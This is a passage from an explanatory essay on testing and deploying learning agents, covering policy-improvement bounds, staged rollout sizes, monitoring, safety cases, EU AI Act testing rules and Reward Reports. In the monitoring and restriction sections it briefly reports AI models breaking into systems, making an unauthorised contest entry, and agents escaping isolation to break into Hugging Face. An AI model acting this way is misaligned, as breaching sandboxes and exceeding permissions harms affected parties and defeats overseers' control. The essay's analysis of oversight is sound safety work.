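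Each time developers improve an agent, the new policy has to pass the gate, and the risks add up. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) put the chance of letting through at least one bad policy in k rounds at no more than 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With δ at 5%, the limit after ten rounds is 50% instead of 10%. Reducing δ to 0.5% would bring it back down to 5%, but each round would need about 60% more data. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar result for robots that update their policies as they run. Their guarantee also weakens in proportion to the number of updates.

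Other methods mix the old policy with the new one. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) keeps the old policy's probability for any action that is rare in the data and optimises the probabilities of the others. If the power plant had hardly ever cut its price in the week after an overload, the new policy would cut it that week with the same probability as the old one. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses the old policy where the evidence is unclear. In over 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, its error rate stayed at or below 5%.

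These methods are cautious, so they learn nothing about the actions they avoid. They can also need a lot of data, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the amount required for each pair of state and action "substantial". Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, observe that most existing guarantees cover only offline problems with few enough states to list in a table. They extend the theory to agents that learn while acting, by keeping each new policy close to the previous one. *SafeAdapt* (2026) certifies a region of safe policies in advance and keeps every update inside it, but the certificate holds only for situations like those in its demonstration data.

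A gate also relies on the environment staying as it was when the log was made, as Thomas and colleagues acknowledge. It protects only the average of whatever the reward function measures, so it is a poor defence against rare disasters. The method puts rewards on a scale from 0, the worst possible outcome, to 1, the best. Suppose ordinary episodes earn between 0 and 1 and a new policy raises the average by 0.1. If c is 1, the last term of the bound falls below this improvement after about 90 episodes. If the reward function also includes a disaster worth −10,000, the improvement shrinks to about a hundred-thousandth of the scale, and the term takes about 860,000 episodes to fall below it. Leaving the disaster out of the reward function avoids this, but the gate then offers no protection against it.

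### How large each stage should be

In a staged deployment, developers release the agent to a few users or places first, and expand only if the results are good. Suppose an agent has a fault that causes a failure in 1 of every 2,000 episodes. A stage of n episodes will contain n/2,000 failures on average, and the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^n

Suppose an agent has a fault that gives it a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing in each episode. The chance of seeing at least one failure is 4.9% in 100 episodes, 39.4% in 1,000 and 99.3% in 10,000. A first stage of 100 episodes is therefore very likely to go well even if the agent has the fault.

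The cost of one failure limits how large a stage can be. Suppose developers will accept up to $5,000 in expected damage per stage.

| Cost of one failure | Largest stage they can afford | Chance that it reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10,000 episodes | 99.3% |
| $10,000 | 1,000 episodes | 39.4% |
| $100,000 | 100 episodes | 4.9% |
| $10 million | 1 episode | 0.05% |

Live testing is thus best at finding the failures that matter least. A small stage also limits damage only during the test. The 100-episode stage will miss the fault 95% of the time. A full release of a million episodes would then have about 500 failures, which would cost $50 million at $100,000 each. Developers facing such rare, costly failures need evidence from other sources before they expand the deployment.

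The table assumes that nobody looks at the results until the stage is over. If the operator notices the first failure immediately and stops the agent, even the 10,000-episode stage will cause only one failure. Fast detection can make a large stage acceptable, provided that a single failure is tolerable.

Good results in one stage justify only a limited expansion. After n episodes without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, by the zero-failure bound. A next stage ten times as large could therefore have up to about 30 failures on average, whatever the value of n. Doubling the size at each stage reduces this to about 6, but the release takes longer because going from 100 episodes to 100,000 requires ten further stages instead of three.

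The choice of participants matters as well as their number. Suppose the power plant tries a policy of brief planned power cuts on its own employees, none of whom depends on medical equipment at home. Testing the policy on more employees would not reveal the danger to customers who depend on such equipment.

### Monitoring and rollback

Operators can watch a deployed agent and restore the old version when something goes wrong, but how much harm this prevents depends on how long they take to notice. An agent that handles 2,000 episodes a day and fails in 1 of every 2,000 will fail about once a day, or about 90 times in three months. Anthropic took roughly three months to discover the first of the break-ins by its models that it disclosed.

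Rollback restores the earlier software but can't undo everything the deployed version did, including any injuries or deaths it caused. OpenAI closed its model's unauthorised contest entry, but other contestants had already seen it and built on it. A service that withdraws a recommender can't immediately restore its users' earlier tastes, and editors who learned to write for the recommender may keep doing so.

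One response is to keep the agent away from actions it can't undo. Nashed and colleagues list ergodicity among the definitions of safety that researchers use, meaning roughly that the agent can always get back to the states it could reach before. A file-management program, for instance, might be allowed to move files but not delete them. To apply this rule in general, however, developers have to know which actions are reversible, and the environment model they would rely on for this may be wrong. For example, moving a file back doesn't undo the damage if another program has already read the empty folder and canceled a customer's order.

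Monitoring also becomes harder when the agent keeps changing. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents*, reviewed 134 academic sources and 27 tools for evaluating language-model agents. They argue that developers should test the whole agent, including its memory, tools and safeguards, and keep doing so after release because agents adapt to what they encounter. They propose using the results to adjust the running agent and improve the offline tests. But each adjustment changes the agent somewhat, so evidence from earlier stages may no longer apply.

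### When one failure is too many

All these methods assume that developers can survive a failure and learn from it. If one failure would be catastrophic, a live test defeats its purpose, because it can reveal the fault only by causing the failure it is meant to prevent. A stage with a 99.3% chance of revealing the fault also has a 99.3% chance of causing the catastrophe, and making the stage smaller reduces both chances equally. If full evaluation requires deployment, that is a reason not to rely on it for failures of this kind, and developers need another basis for deciding whether to deploy.

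Developers could write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case can combine proofs, simulations and expert judgement, and reviewers can challenge it before anyone is at risk. But it inherits the weaknesses of the offline tests it cites, and Xia and colleagues note that it needs continual updating as conditions change.

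The argument may also contain a mistake, as Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010 about risk estimates in general. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its reasoning is flawed, in which case the true risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 11 in a million. Most of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so lowering the argument's own estimate would hardly reduce the total.

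Developers can also restrict what the agent can do, for example by giving it read-only access or requiring a person to approve each payment. An agent without access to a valve can't open it unless it gets around the restriction, as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. But restrictions also limit what developers learn. A year of good behaviour with read-only access is weak evidence about how the agent will behave when it can write, so loosening a restriction is in effect a new first deployment.

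Not deploying an agent avoids the harm it would do in use, but also gives up its benefits. If Waymo's figures are roughly right, keeping its cars off the road until their safety was beyond doubt would have led to hundreds more injury crashes, because people would have driven those miles instead. The case for deploying before safety is certain is much weaker for an agent whose worst failure would harm far more people than its normal operation could help. If one developer holds back, a competitor may still release a similar agent, but that doesn't make the first developer's release any safer.

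Supporters of gradual release, including OpenAI, reply that real use reveals things that laboratory testing can't. This argument is most convincing where people react to the agent, as when editors rewrite their headlines or fraudsters look for a way to profit, because those people are absent from the laboratory. Waiting is also risky. If a developer releases nothing for years and then releases a much more capable agent, neither the developer nor anyone else will have experience of how smaller failures develop.

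The disagreement is largely about whether small failures give warning of large ones. Sometimes they do. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses at least 19 times in Austin without hitting anyone, so there was time to investigate before a child was hurt. But a record of minor collisions would not have shown that a Cruise car would drag a person trapped underneath it. Gradual release is a reasonable way to learn about faults that first appear in mild forms, but it only delays the harm from a fault whose first appearance could be catastrophic.

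### Legal rules on live testing

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for testing high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, on real people before the systems go on the market. In the version adopted in 2024, Article 60 requires developers to submit a test plan to a national authority for approval, and limits a test to six months, extendable by six more. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's decisions. That last condition is easier to meet for a system that recommends job applicants than for one that steers a vehicle.

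Developers must also register the test and keep details such as its identification number and their contact information up to date, under the annex reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 9 Information to be submitted upon the registration*. The Act's exemption for research on systems that are not yet on the market does not cover real-world testing, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026).

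Article 61 requires participants' freely given, informed consent before the test begins. Developers must first give them clear information, including the test's purpose and any inconvenience it may cause, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*. The 2024 Act exempts some law-enforcement tests that would be impossible if consent had to be sought. It also defines a subject as someone who participates in the test, so the consent rule gives little protection to a passer-by.

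The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*). It extended the rules on real-world testing to more products from 2 August 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*), the same day Articles 60 and 61 began to apply. The new *Article 60a* lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in a further group of products, which in the 2024 Act includes cars and aircraft.

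After release, Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout the systems' lifetime, to check that they still meet the Act's requirements. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists the monitoring rules as in force since 27 July 2026, with a grace period. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the deadlines for high-risk systems have moved to 2027 and 2028. Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, have until 2 December 2027, and those built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up the necessary authorities. Europe therefore has rules for testing these systems on people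 well before most of the requirements for the systems themselves take effect.

Since 2018, California's Department of Motor Vehicles has regulated self-driving cars in stages, with separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and deployment to the public. After the Cruise crash in October 2023, the department suspended the company's two driverless permits but still allowed it to test with safety drivers, which moved it back to the first stage. The department also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Even with sensible stages, a regulator can make the wrong decision if the operator controls the evidence.

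### Reward Reports and embedded evaluators

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that developers would update for as long as an agent is in use. The document describes the system, what its designers want it to optimise and why, whom it may affect, how it works, how they have evaluated it and how they plan to maintain it. A change-log at the end records each revision.

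Developers publish Model Cards, short descriptions of a trained model and its test results. Gilbert and colleagues argue that issuing a new card with each version isn't enough for an agent, because a card doesn't record what the designers expected to happen in use or what evidence would prove them wrong. In a Reward Report, the power plant's designers could write that they expect overloads on 1% of days at the lower price and will reconsider after two in a month. Later operators would then know which assumption to check and when to doubt it.

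Gilbert and colleagues wrote example Reward Reports for BlenderBot 3, Meta's chatbot, and for a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic-control system. The traffic example is hypothetical, and the examples show how to fill in a report more than whether reports prevent harm. The reports also depend on someone noticing a change and being willing to record it, and a company may not want to record a change that makes its product look dangerous.

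Outside evaluators could check such records against what the agent has done. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators to be embedded in AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could look for incidents that a company has missed or would rather not publish, but the pledges are voluntary, and the evaluators would still depend on the company for access to its records.
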